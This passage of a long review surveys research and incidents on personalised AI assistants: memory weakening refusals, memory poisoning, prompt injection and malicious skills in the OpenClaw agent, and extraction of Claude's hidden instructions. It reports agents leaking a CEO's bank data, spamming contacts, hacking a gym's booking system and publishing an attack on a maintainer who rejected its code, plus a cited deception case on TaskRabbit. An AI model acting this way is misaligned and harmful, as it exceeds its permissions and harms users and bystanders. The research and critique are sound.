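| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% | 30.9% |

Memory increased the average rate for every model with every system. The increases ranged from 3.7 to 21.9 percentage points. The paper reports them relative to the starting rates, as 15.8% to 243.7%.

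Mem0 was the least harmful memory system for four of the five models. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its more abstract notes, since systems that kept detailed records of events usually did more harm. But Mem0's notes tend to omit an assistant's corrections, which made sycophancy worse in Bensal and colleagues' tests.

The figures have some limitations. An answer counted as harmful is not always very dangerous, since the requests include "Should I sell sex?" and a demand to explain why the president is stupid. The models tested are no longer the newest, and the tests used single requests instead of long conversations.

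A further experiment supports the explanation that memories weaken refusals by making a request seem reasonable. The researchers added harmless conversations on one theme, such as money worries or loneliness, to some users' histories. Harmful answers increased mainly in categories related to the theme, while the rate in unrelated categories stayed about the same or fell. If any extra text weakened refusals, harmful answers should have increased more evenly across categories.

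The researchers also wrote 1,986 harmful requests to suit each person's life and plans. Without memory, a model answered these about as often as the general requests, but with memory it answered them much more often. The largest increase was for Deborah, who has lost family and friends and relies on the assistant for emotional support. Evan, whose conversations are mostly about daily routines, had the lowest rate.

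Guo and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen3-8B's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding memories moved harmful requests towards the harmless side. This fits their explanation, but adding any harmless text might have a similar effect, so the themed conversations are better evidence.

### A reminder not to make excuses

Guo and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. A model first checks whether any retrieved memory might make the user's request seem legitimate. If so, the software inserts a short reminder not to use personal information to justify or soften a dangerous request. The memories stay in the prompt, so the model can still use them for other purposes. The researchers tested the remedy on GPT-4o-mini with three memory systems, and separately measured how well each system could still answer questions about past conversations.

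| Memory system | Harmful answers before | With the reminder | Recall score before | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7% | 24.1% | 30.0 | 24.4 |

On average, the reminder reduced harmful answers by about 27.4%. With MemOS and MemU, the rate of harmful answers fell below GPT-4o-mini's 23.1% rate without memory, and recall hardly changed, but A-Mem lost almost a fifth of its recall score. Memory had harmed GPT-4o-mini less than any other model, so the reminder still needs testing on models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, where memory did much more harm. Further tests could also measure how often the reminder makes a model refuse a hiker's genuine question about campfires.

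### How both results can be true

PENGUIN and PS-Bench mostly measure different dangers. In PENGUIN, people ask legitimate questions, and the danger is that general advice won't suit them. In PS-Bench, the request itself is the problem, and the right response is usually the same whoever makes it. The same facts about a user could therefore make a model do better on PENGUIN and worse on PS-Bench.

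The conflict between the two benchmarks is harder to explain for self-harm, which both cover. Some PS-Bench users write that they want to end their lives and ask how. Knowing more about such a person should make an assistant more careful, but memory raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of harmful answers in this category from 1.0% to between 20.4% and 39.8%, depending on the memory system. The benchmarks may disagree because PENGUIN puts an explicit warning in the profile, such as "Self-Harm: Yes", while PS-Bench's memories come from ordinary conversations and contain at most indirect signs of the danger. Running both tests with the same information would test this explanation.

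A safe system would need to distinguish facts that change what is safe for the user from facts that only make a request sound innocent. Ben takes warfarin, which affects which painkillers he can take safely. Audrey's hiking would be irrelevant if she asked how to burn down a house, and she doesn't need to be a hiker to get help with a campfire. A simple precaution is to decide whether to refuse based on the request alone, then use personal information to adapt the answer or add protection. Stored facts could then make the assistant more careful, but they could not lead it to answer a request it would refuse from a stranger.

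This rule has a drawback when the user's role matters. A nurse may have a good reason to ask how much of a drug is lethal, and a stored note about her job could give the assistant useful context. But the note might be false, or somebody else might be using her account. For questions this dangerous, a provider could require separate proof of her profession instead of relying on the stored note.

*PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a system that uses the user's profile when deciding whether to refuse. It uses the request and profile to estimate several kinds of harm, then combines the estimates into a risk score from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, it allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses but offers an alternative, or refuses outright. Using the profile can protect a vulnerable user from an answer that would be safe for others. But if a reassuring profile can also lower the score,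 the system could repeat Audrey's problem. It would be safer if the profile could only raise the score.

### Training on harmless personal data

Personal information can also weaken a model's refusals when it is used to fine-tune the model's weights. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that fine-tuning a model for a narrow task, even on harmless data, can lead it to answer harmful requests it would have refused before. The likely cause is the same catastrophic forgetting that made Deng's adapters worse at following instructions.

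In 2025, Dong and colleagues found safety losses in reward models, which judge answers instead of writing them, so this newer evidence is only indirect. Anyone who trains a per-user adapter can check for the problem by comparing the model's responses to the same harmful requests before and after training. It is worth repeating the check whenever the adapter learns from new messages, because the loss may build up gradually.

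### The risks of keeping the data

The facts that helped most in PENGUIN, such as a user's mental health, are also among the facts people most want to keep private. A system can avoid part of this conflict by asking for such facts when needed, as RAISE does, and deleting the answers afterwards. The user then has to answer again next time, but the system keeps no permanent record that could leak.

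Users can also reveal things unintentionally. Luo and colleagues warn that a system can infer sensitive characteristics from a person's clicks, corrections and past conversations. For example, someone who often asks about late rent and payday loans has probably revealed that they have money trouble. Even a correct inference can embarrass the user if someone else sees it.

Even an accurate fact that the user shared willingly can do harm in the wrong setting. In one PS-Bench example, a user mentions their home address while looking for a pizza, and someone later asks the assistant to confirm the address it has on record. That could be the user filling in a form, or an abusive former partner holding the user's phone.

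In October 2026 Shane Mac, head of XMTP Labs, reported that an AI agent had posted his bank balances in Slack, the company's workplace chat service. According to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, he used several Grok Bots as assistants. One had access to his bank account and was supposed to send a monthly summary only to him, and another had access to Slack. Other executives could see his balance, income and spending for about two hours. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) and other press reports rely on Mac's own account, so an independent investigation may change the details.

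Mac had sensibly given the finance agent no access to Slack. But the agents could pass information to each other, and *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) traces the leak to the cloud computer they shared. Separate permissions offer little protection if agents can share information. Mac says nobody asked for the post, and he has since disconnected his personal accounts.

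Courts and police may also demand stored conversations. In May 2025 a federal judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The requirement lasted several months. Words typed into a chatbot generally lack the special legal protection that usually covers the same words said to a doctor or lawyer, and a long memory makes the record more revealing.

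Outsiders can also add false information to an assistant's memory. Luo and colleagues describe attacks that do this through an apparently ordinary exchange. The false entry may have no effect for weeks, until a related question causes the assistant to retrieve it. By then the user may not know where it came from. Recording the source of each entry would make false ones easier to find, and the assistant could ask the user before saving anything from a stranger's message or a website.

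### OpenClaw

OpenClaw combines many of these risks. It is a free, open-source agent that the developer Peter Steinberger launched in late 2025 as Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can work with the user's accounts and files. Its language model may run on the same computer or on a company's servers. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* explains that OpenClaw keeps its settings, long-term memory and skills in text files, which the agent can change. Users can write a "soul document" that describes the agent's character.

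Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* points out that an agent like OpenClaw has access to private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages. This combination makes it a good target for prompt injection, and lasting memory makes delayed attacks possible too. Kaspersky and Palo Alto Networks both sell security products, but the argument follows from how OpenClaw works.

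The agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, first used OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts. In a chatbot, the same fault would have affected only the chat window.

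Skills, the add-ons that let OpenClaw do new things, are another weakness. Fortune (2026) explains that the agent chooses when to use skills and how to combine them, so a small mistake in its permissions can have large effects. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis* reports that Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. At one point, 42,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed to the internet, though not necessarily compromised, and a flaw allowed an attacker to take over a personal installation with a single click.

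People who have never used OpenClaw can be harmed too. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent with the account name crabby-rathbun. The agent then published an article attacking him for "prejudice". Willison (2026) concluded that the agent appeared to run on OpenClaw. According to Shambaugh's account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment.

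In an earlier post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh considered whether a person had requested the article or had told the agent in its soul document to retaliate when crossed. The second possibility shows why a character file deserves as much care as a list of permissions. Someone might write "stand up for yourself" to make an agent less timid in conversation, but the instruction would still apply when a stranger rejects its work. It was also hard to find out who was responsible, a problem that *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists among the system's risks.

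An agent can also harm other people while serving its user. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) reports a case in which somebody lost their place on a waiting list. The danger is similar to the one in PS-Bench, where a model helps its user at others' expense, but OpenClaw can carry out the harmful act itself. Guo and colleagues did not test agents with tools, so the extent to which memory increases that risk is unknown.

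OpenClaw has changed since most of these incidents. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists updates to its memory, skills and security, so some flaws from early 2026 may no longer exist. Users still have to choose how much access to give the agent. They can give it its own email account, forward only the messages it needs, and require approval before it sends anything. These restrictions would limit the damage from a bad instruction, a false memory or a malicious skill, but they would also make the agent less useful. An agent that could read only forwarded messages, for example, might not have found the tyre size of Josh Woodward's minivan.

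## What have hobbyists found by building systems for themselves?

While OpenClaw's users adapt an agent that somebody else designed, other people build the personal part themselves, by training a model on their own messages or writing a long description of themselves for a chatbot to read. *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages* (2023) reports that Ross Lazerowitz spent only $83.20 training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 140,000 of his own Slack messages. When he asked the model for a 500-word blog post, it replied that it would work on it in the morning.

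In a hobbyist experiment, the same person is usually the designer, the subject and the judge, so their description of what the system did is more useful than their opinion of how well it worked.

### Models trained on private messages

A promise to do something tomorrow is normal in a Slack message but doesn't work as a blog post. *The Logistics Gap* (2026) describes the same problem in more detail. It began with about 46,000 messages that two people exchanged over several years on Facebook Messenger and SMS. After filtering, 32,574 remained, split almost evenly between the two. It used each person's messages to fine-tune a separate copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. The fine-tuning used QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter while keeping the base model compressed. Each model took about an hour to train on one consumer graphics card.

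The author then ran five conversations between the two models, each thirty turns long. The opening lines were about evening plans, stress at work, Instagram, dinner and a concert. Within fifteen turns, the models in every conversation were making arrangements, talking about sleep or repeating themselves. In the dinner conversation, they settled on takeaway and then described walking to each other's doors. In another, one model complained of stress, the other advised sleep, and they ended up trading bigger and bigger compliments.

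The author explains that people text mainly to make arrangements. They argue, joke and confide in each other in person or on the phone, which leaves no text to train on. A model trained on the messages therefore learns how its owner plans an evening but very little about what the owner thinks.

Other builders have reported similar results. *The Logistics Gap* cites Edward Donner, who trained Llama 2 on 240,000 messages and found that the model produced imaginary colleagues who endlessly rescheduled meetings. Alessandro Romano's model, trained on five years of Telegram chats, answered unrelated questions with a time of day because so many of his messages were about when to play games. Donner's dataset was several times as large as the one used in *The Logistics Gap*, so more messages of the same kind did not solve the problem.

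The explanation is plausible but untested. The author did not put two untrained copies of Qwen3-8B through the same conversations, and small models left to talk to each other often fall into loops anyway. The trained models also lost features of the messages. Emoji use fell from 6% to zero, exclamation marks from 8% to zero, and vocabulary became 23% less varied. Some of the flatness must have come from the training or from how the models chose their words, so the author's claim that the models faithfully represent the medium goes too far. Donner eventually got better results by changing his prompts and the format of his data.

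The experiment also calls for caution because AI writes the posts on Ashita Orbis, the blog that published it. When GPT-5.4 checked 448 claims from 38 of the posts, nearly 4% needed substantive correction.

The author suggests mixing in emails, essays and other writing by the same two people, but has not reported trying it. Variety alone may not be enough. In *Longitudinal Persona Modeling*, sumukshashidhar had about five years of emails, texts, chat logs, blog posts and tweets, and still found it "remarkably difficult" to make a model that could pass for its owner.

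### Journals and notes

*JohanGPT* (2024) describes a model trained on much more reflective text, a private journal in which Johan had written several hundred words nearly every day for two years. He used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and labelled the paragraphs alternately as user and assistant messages, so the model learned to answer one paragraph with the next.

The resulting model wrote at length about identity, imitation and its relation to Johan, and never tried to arrange a dinner. He felt that it understood him as few people do. He did not measure this, and he accepts that its remarks on "vibe shifts", one of his favourite subjects, could have come from general knowledge. The training format may also explain part of the feeling, because a model trained to continue someone's thoughts will tend to extend them and rarely dispute them.

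Analysing a journal does not always produce insight, however. *I used a local LLM to analyze my journal entries* describes an experiment that its author calls a failure, because a few evenings of programming produced charts of the year that only confirmed what the author already knew. The system extracted facts from the entries rather than imitating their writer, so it was less able to flatter or surprise its owner.

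Jan Kirchner, who works on AI alignment, has tried both training a model on his notes and having a model read them. In *Making of #IAN* (2021), he describes spending a two-week holiday fine-tuning GPT-J, an early open model, on about 50 megabytes of his notes, emails and chats. He enjoyed its ideas for drawings and tattoos, but often had to ask several times to get a good one. When he asked for the capital of Spain, the model generated more questions. When he gave it the start of a sentence to finish, it completed it with Seville on the first attempt and Madrid on the second.

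Privacy limited how he could use the model. Its training text included other people's conversations with him, which he thought acceptable as long as he used it like a private notebook. He kept the weights to himself and would let others question it only under his supervision. Its output had not yet described a real event, but he thought a careful analyst might extract one from the model.

Kirchner stopped using the system when his free access to Google's processors ended. It had also failed at its main purpose, bringing some order to his notes. During a week off in 2025, he built a replacement, described in *Making of IAN v2* (2025), that needs no personalised training. For each of his most frequent topics, Claude Sonnet 4 searched his notes and wrote a report that separates observations from inferences and links each observation to its source. When he writes a correction in his journal,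 the system proposes a change to the report, which he accepts or rejects.

He accepts more than 95% of these changes. This is encouraging, but a bored reviewer would also accept most of them, and he did not test his attention by planting false ones. The reports can also emphasise the wrong things. More than 300 mentions of coffee led Claude to write solemnly about its role in his life.

The new system can find details Kirchner has forgotten and point to the note they came from, and he considers it better than the old one in every way that matters. Claude Sonnet 4 is a far stronger model than GPT-J, so the comparison does not show that retrieval beats training. Kirchner had also tried adding retrieval to the old system, without success.

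Several of these builders concluded that the kind of text matters more than the amount. Kirchner guessed in 2021 that a good model of a person might need little data if it was of very high quality. *I fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on my blog* attributes its model's recognisable output mostly to posts about the author's own thinking. The author had not yet compared the model with one trained without those posts, or tested whether it could predict their views on new subjects.

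Better evidence comes from *Panza* (2024), a formal study of a system that writes emails in its user's style. The system combines fine-tuning with retrieval, and generally needed fewer than 100 emails to produce credible results. It learns from emails to write emails, whereas Lazerowitz gave his model 140,000 chat messages and asked for an essay. How useful a person's messages are may therefore depend on what the model is asked to write. A message like "OK, see you at eight" doesn't help a model learn someone's politics, but it does help the model learn to answer their texts.

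### Copying a voice

Lydon, in *I Trained an LLM on 75K of My Own Messages*, accepts this limit and gives the personal model a smaller task. Claude or another large model writes a draft, and a small model rewrites it in Lydon's voice. Lydon fine-tuned the small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, for about 17 hours on a home computer. The training data were 75,329 pieces of Lydon's writing and speech from as far back as 2004, including texts, emails, work chats and transcribed recordings. Lydon first removed names, addresses and amounts of money, and also removed quoted replies because they would have trained the model on other people's writing.

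Lydon gave the same 12 prompts to the model before and after training and compared the answers without labels. When asked for thoughts on the new iPhone, the original model wrote an enthusiastic review, while the trained version replied, "I have the 17". The differences were so large that Lydon could almost certainly tell which version wrote each answer. The comparison also left out the main alternative, Claude with detailed instructions about Lydon's style. Lydon admits that the test used conversation, although the model is meant to rewrite drafts. The model is also weaker on long texts because nearly half of its training samples were iMessages.

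One answer shows why style and judgement need separate tests. Given a colleague's message asking for a code review, the trained model replied that it was in the office and would do the review after getting home. Lydon liked the terse tone and the definite time. But the model had no information about where Lydon was that day, so sending the reply would have given the colleague a made-up location and committed Lydon to an evening's work.

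In the LessWrong post *I finally got ChatGPT to sound like me*, lsusr tried to get a similar effect without any training. He had published enough online that he expected ChatGPT-4o's training data to include his writing. When he asked it to write in his style, he judged the result to be "10% me and 90% generic drivel". He then had ChatGPT describe how he differed from similar writers, and told it to exaggerate those qualities until the result became a satire of him. He also had it criticise and revise its drafts.

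The result was a guide to becoming the most rational person on Earth in 30 days. Despite the title he chose, lsusr thought ChatGPT good enough to satirise him but not to write for him. He liked some passages and found the individual sentences fine, but complained that the piece had no jokes, gave in to consensus and had little point as a whole. He told a reader that ChatGPT had a fair grasp of his tone but "doesn't think like me".

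Readers disagreed about how much ChatGPT had really recognised. One compared its description of lsusr to a flattering horoscope, but others thought it got a few things right. Another suggested testing this by putting a candidate prompt before his real posts and measuring the probability the model assigns to each word. The best prompt is the one that makes his writing most probable. Nobody in the discussion reported running this test.

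Builders also disagree about whether prompts are enough to copy a style. One game designer gave Claude writing samples, corrected its attempts, and felt that the likeness rose from 60% to 90% within a few rounds. *From Prompting to Fine-tuning* reports that prompting with a few sample articles, or with passages retrieved for each text, did not reproduce its author's style. A reader of lsusr's post had heard from someone who imitated the reader's writing that assistants such as ChatGPT gave embarrassing results, while a model without assistant training caught the reader's voice almost at once. These builders used different models and judged the results themselves, so their reports do not establish whether prompts are enough.

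Friends can be harder to convince than the owner. Before working on style, the game designer gave Claude a few pages of personal information and had it answer questions from friends. The friends saw Claude's answer beside the designer's own and correctly identified the designer's every time, although they were sometimes only 60% sure. A later version with improved style might have done better, but the designer had not yet tested it on them.

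*Sideloading* (Turchin, 2024) describes almost the opposite difficulty from Lydon's. Turchin spent about a month building a prompted model of himself, with roughly 300,000 tokens of facts about his life and another 800,000 tokens, mostly diaries from 15 years, as its long-term memory. He estimated that the model was about 70% accurate on facts but only 20% on what he calls "vibe", and it produced almost no new insights.

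A model trained on a person's words therefore seems to imitate their style more easily than a prompted model, which is better at facts it can look up. Deng found much the same division when testing adapters and retrieval. Judgement was a problem for both kinds of system. Turchin's model produced few new ideas, and Lydon's invented an evening plan.

Turchin also found that adding more facts could make the imitation worse. If the main description includes his old literature teacher's name, the model mentions her far more often than he does. He recommends putting the most predictive facts first, such as age and native language, and keeping rarely used memories in a separate file for the model to search.

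### A personality profile for an assistant

Psyche, an open-source project described in *Building Your Own Personality Profile with AI* (2026), looks for predictive facts through psychological measurement. Its purpose is to help an assistant suit its user, and it combines three methods:

- 17 established questionnaires, which take about 75 minutes
- a language model's assessment of the user's writing, preferably at least 100,000 words from several settings
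- an interview with ten open questions about matters such as values, relationships and stress.

The original weights were 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20, which add up to 0.75 because the builder left room for other methods. Dividing each by 0.75 gives working weights of about 0.47, 0.27 and 0.27. These weights reflect the builder's judgement of each method's reliability, and nobody has tuned them to predict what users prefer.

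A fourth method counted words in 200 categories. The builder dropped it after finding that it measured what people wrote about more than their personality. For example, someone who writes mostly about funerals is not necessarily gloomy. The method's scores for the five main personality traits all fell within 3.2 points of one another, however extreme the person's traits were.

Judging personality from text is also uncertain. The builder relies on a 2024 study in which a chatbot's estimates correlated with people's questionnaire scores at about 0.44 when it asked questions designed to reveal personality, but at only 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in those scores (0.44² ≈ 0.19). Psyche works from existing writing and cannot ask questions, so its estimates may be less accurate.

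The last step turns the scores into about 500 words of instructions. The builder argues that a label such as "High Openness" doesn't tell the assistant what to do, unlike an instruction such as "state conclusions directly". This is sensible, but *Building Your Own Personality Profile with AI* reports that nobody has checked whether the instructions measurably change Claude's answers. The builder proposes a blind test in which the user rates answers to 30 prompts from a model given no profile, trait labels, the short instructions or the full profile. A fifth set of answers, based on a stranger's profile, would show whether the instructions suit this user in particular or would improve answers for anyone.

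### A therapist that needed revising

The game designer who tested Claude on friends also spent six weeks using it as a home-made therapist called Coach. Coach was a Claude project with written instructions and an "about me" file. At the end of each chat, Claude summarised the conversation and updated the file. The designer was also arranging to see human therapists.

| Week | Use | What happened |
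|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning tasks and a career decision | Talking problems through helped |
| 2 | None | The designer forgot about Coach |
| 3 | Small goals, then larger life decisions | The designer became active again and found useful information faster |
| 4 | Painful subjects | Claude mirrored the designer's distress and made it worse |
| 5 | The same subjects, in a new chat with new rules | Claude refused to continue, and the designer was annoyed, then calmed down |
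| 6 | Everyday decisions | Claude argued too much, so the designer changed the rules again |

The designer blamed the trouble in week 4 partly on the length of the chat. As the chat grew, the instructions were further back and seemed to affect the answers less. The new rules told Claude to interrupt harmful trains of thought, even against orders, and to discourage the designer from relying on it too much. At first Claude also had to repeat the rules at the end of every reply. The designer later found it more reliable to end each message with a short reminder to apply them.

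In week 6, the new rules led Claude to press the designer to spend $450 on an airport hotel during a ten-hour layover, which the designer could not sensibly afford. An assistant must sometimes object to be of help in a crisis, but telling it to object may make it do so when nothing is wrong.

It is hard to tell which change helped in week 5, because the designer started a new chat, rewrote the rules and had Claude repeat them at nearly the same time. The designer also says the improvement in week 3 may have been a coincidence. After the trial, Coach continued to help with planning, but the designer began losing hours to research with Claude on unrelated subjects. The designer advises being very cautious about using a chatbot for deeper therapy, because the user has to notice when the chatbot is reinforcing a harmful pattern, and someone caught in the pattern may not.

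*On LLM therapy* recommends a similar arrangement, in which Claude writes a summary after each session and the user uploads it for later ones. It warns that some summaries are wrong and will distort later sessions unless the user corrects them. An editable file makes errors easy to correct, but the user has to reread it to find them.

Builders sometimes also change themselves to suit the system. The builder who ran the Llama experiment became more determined to write every day and to publish more posts about their own thinking, since those seemed to improve the model. Kirchner suggested, half in jest, that he could get better results by changing what he counted as good output, and wondered why he shouldn't get a tattoo because an AI told him to. Both systems gave their owners a reason to behave differently, though neither had the goal of influencing them.

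### Does imitation lead to flattery?

The harshest report comes from a commenter on the LessWrong version of Gwern's essay, who tried rewriting models' answers to resemble the commenter's own style and fine-tuning models to match the commenter's behaviour. The results were "always extremely biased", and the commenter concluded that matching a person's wishes cannot be separated from sycophancy. This is an impression without measurements, and the commenter doesn't name the fine-tuned models, describe the training data or quote any output.

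Another participant in the same discussion reported the reverse. After several years of trying to use language models for intellectual work, this person had the most success when the models imitated that person or other people, and less with the assistant persona. A third said the worst breakdowns they had seen were in models that leaned too far towards simulating humans. Neither gave measurements.

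The two main reports may be about different uses of a model. Asking a model to write as a particular critic produces that critic's objections, while training one to reproduce your own choices gives you back your own opinions, including the mistaken ones. The compliments in *The Logistics Gap* suggest another source of agreement, because close friends rarely argue at length by text, so a model trained on their messages learns from few examples of disagreement.

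A builder could test this with the Reddit quarrels that Jain and colleagues used. The builder would rewrite each quarrel as their own and ask the model "Was I wrong?" before and after the personal training. If the trained model excuses the builder more often than it excuses a stranger who tells the same story, it has learned to favour its owner. If it excuses everyone more often than before, the training has probably weakened its judgement in general.

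## What can hobbyist experiments tell us about deployed assistants?

A hobbyist's system usually runs on a different model from ChatGPT or Claude and lacks their hidden instructions and filters, so a deployed assistant may not behave the same way. However, outside users have several times reported faults in deployed assistants that the companies' own tests had missed. Such reports can show that a fault occurs, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs or why.

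### What outsiders are well placed to notice

Many formal tests of personalisation use a single message from an invented user, and even Jain and colleagues followed their students for only two weeks. The designer who built Coach, an AI therapist, used it for six weeks, and two faults appeared that a two-week trial would have missed. Coach mirrored the designer's distress in week 4 and argued too much in week 6, after the designer had changed its rules.

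People who use a system in their own lives also have something at stake. The designer knew the $450 airport hotel Coach recommended was unaffordable, but a paid annotator might have rated the same advice as considerate.

Builders can also alter a system to find out what causes a behaviour. Someone who runs an open model at home can remove its instructions, change its training data or measure its internal activations. A ChatGPT user can change the settings but not the weights or the company's instructions.

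Outsiders also notice behaviour that nobody thought to test. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update, and users complained within days.

### The document inside Claude

Richard Weiss was trying to extract the hidden instructions of Claude Opus 4.5 on its release date when the model produced a section called "soul_overview". Models often invent parts of their instructions, so the section could easily have been made up. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Weiss regenerated the answer ten times and found only one difference, a missing remark in brackets. He eventually recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens that set out the values Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

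Ten repetitions were strong evidence in this case because text that a model makes up varies between attempts. If a model had a 99% chance of repeating its earlier choice at each token, it would reproduce a made-up 1,000-token passage only about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004).

The agreement suggested that Claude had memorised the text, but it didn't show where the text came from. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on that document. She added that the extracted versions were mostly faithful but not always accurate. Willison waited for this confirmation before reporting the discovery. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* says Weiss had described the discovery in a lengthy LessWrong post.

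Anthropic published the full document as Claude's constitution in January 2026. It is over 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*), much longer than the text Weiss recovered. Askell had said the document was still changing, so the difference in length doesn't show how much Weiss's version left out.

Weiss questioned Claude itself, so he did not have to assume that a finding about one system would hold for another. His success is a good argument for letting outsiders test deployed assistants, but a weaker one for testing home-made systems in their place.

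### Goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's users also noticed that it had started mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company checked the model's verbal habits in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, because of complaints that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that by March 2026 some users were complaining that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation".

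OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. The reward signal for the Nerdy style had tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers given without those instructions. OpenAI thinks that some of the model's own answers that mentioned goblins then became training data, which reinforced the habit.

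The users were right that something had changed, but they could hardly have found the cause. OpenAI needed its traffic records, reward scores and training data to find it. A user who liked fantasy novels might reasonably have blamed the assistant's memory instead.

### The same model in a different product

Hidden instructions can conceal a habit that the model still has. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins, so staff noticed the habit again when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reports that the instruction, which also covers raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, appears in a document OpenAI posted on GitHub. A hobbyist who used GPT-5.5 without that instruction would probably see more mentions of goblins than Codex users do.

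A product can also be at fault when the model is working normally. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and explained the change in the product.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the agent forgetful. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn.
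- On 16 April it added a hidden instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code. One evaluation showed a 3% drop.

None of these changes affected the API, which programmers use to send requests directly to the model. A hobbyist who tested Claude through the API would therefore have found nothing wrong, and might have concluded that the complaints were imaginary. Similarly, an unrelated change to how the software displayed reasoning hid the bug from Anthropic's own staff in most of their sessions, and the company now wants more of them to use the exact version that customers get.

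Users of the same product can also get different results on the same day. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, about 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour. Once the system had sent a user to the wrong server, it tended to send that user's later messages there too, so one person could get a run of bad answers while a colleague got none. Even if each request had been routed independently, someone who sent 20 requests at the 0.8% rate would have had an 85% chance of avoiding the bug (0.992²⁰ ≈ 0.85).

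Anthropic's evaluations missed this fault, and the company had trouble telling the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The users were right, but nobody seems to have counted how many similar complaints are wrong, so a few confirmed cases don't show how reliable such reports usually are.

### Clever Hans and the chatbot

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. The comparison is aimed at professional researchers, but it applies at least as well to hobbyists.

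Washoe, a chimpanzee raised like a child by two researchers, learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But she might have been signing "water" for the water and "bird" for the bird. Nobody had worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance.

The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language. When he later went through the recordings and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim with the signs they expected. The same thing had happened decades earlier with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's breathing. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and mostly repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results,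 funding for the research collapsed.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in AI research. In a well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, and the prompts have never been made public. Another study reported that models cheat at chess, but its definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which could simply be bad ones. They also warn that a menacing story can make an ordinary result seem sinister. For example, nobody worries if a model wavers after being told to recommend one dessert and then learning that another is better, but the same wavering looks like a wish to survive when the instructions conflict over whether to shut down.

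A hobbyist can cue a model the way trainers cued the chimpanzee Nim. Someone who has spent months building a model of themselves hopes to see a likeness and may ask questions that bring it out. Those questions stay in the model's context window, and the model generates text that fits them.

Selective posting makes the problem worse. If a strange reply occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a million conversations will produce about ten. People are likely to post those ten online and say nothing about the rest. The transcripts may all be real, but a reader can't calculate from them how often such replies occur.

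Language models are much easier to study than apes, though. Terrace had to watch many hours of video, while a hobbyist can save every word that might have cued the model and run the same conversation hundreds of times with one sentence changed. Many of the mistakes that Summerfield and colleagues describe are therefore easy to avoid. They also accept that anecdotes are useful, provided that researchers go on to measure how often the behaviour occurs. OpenAI did this with the goblins.

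### What the persona selection model predicts

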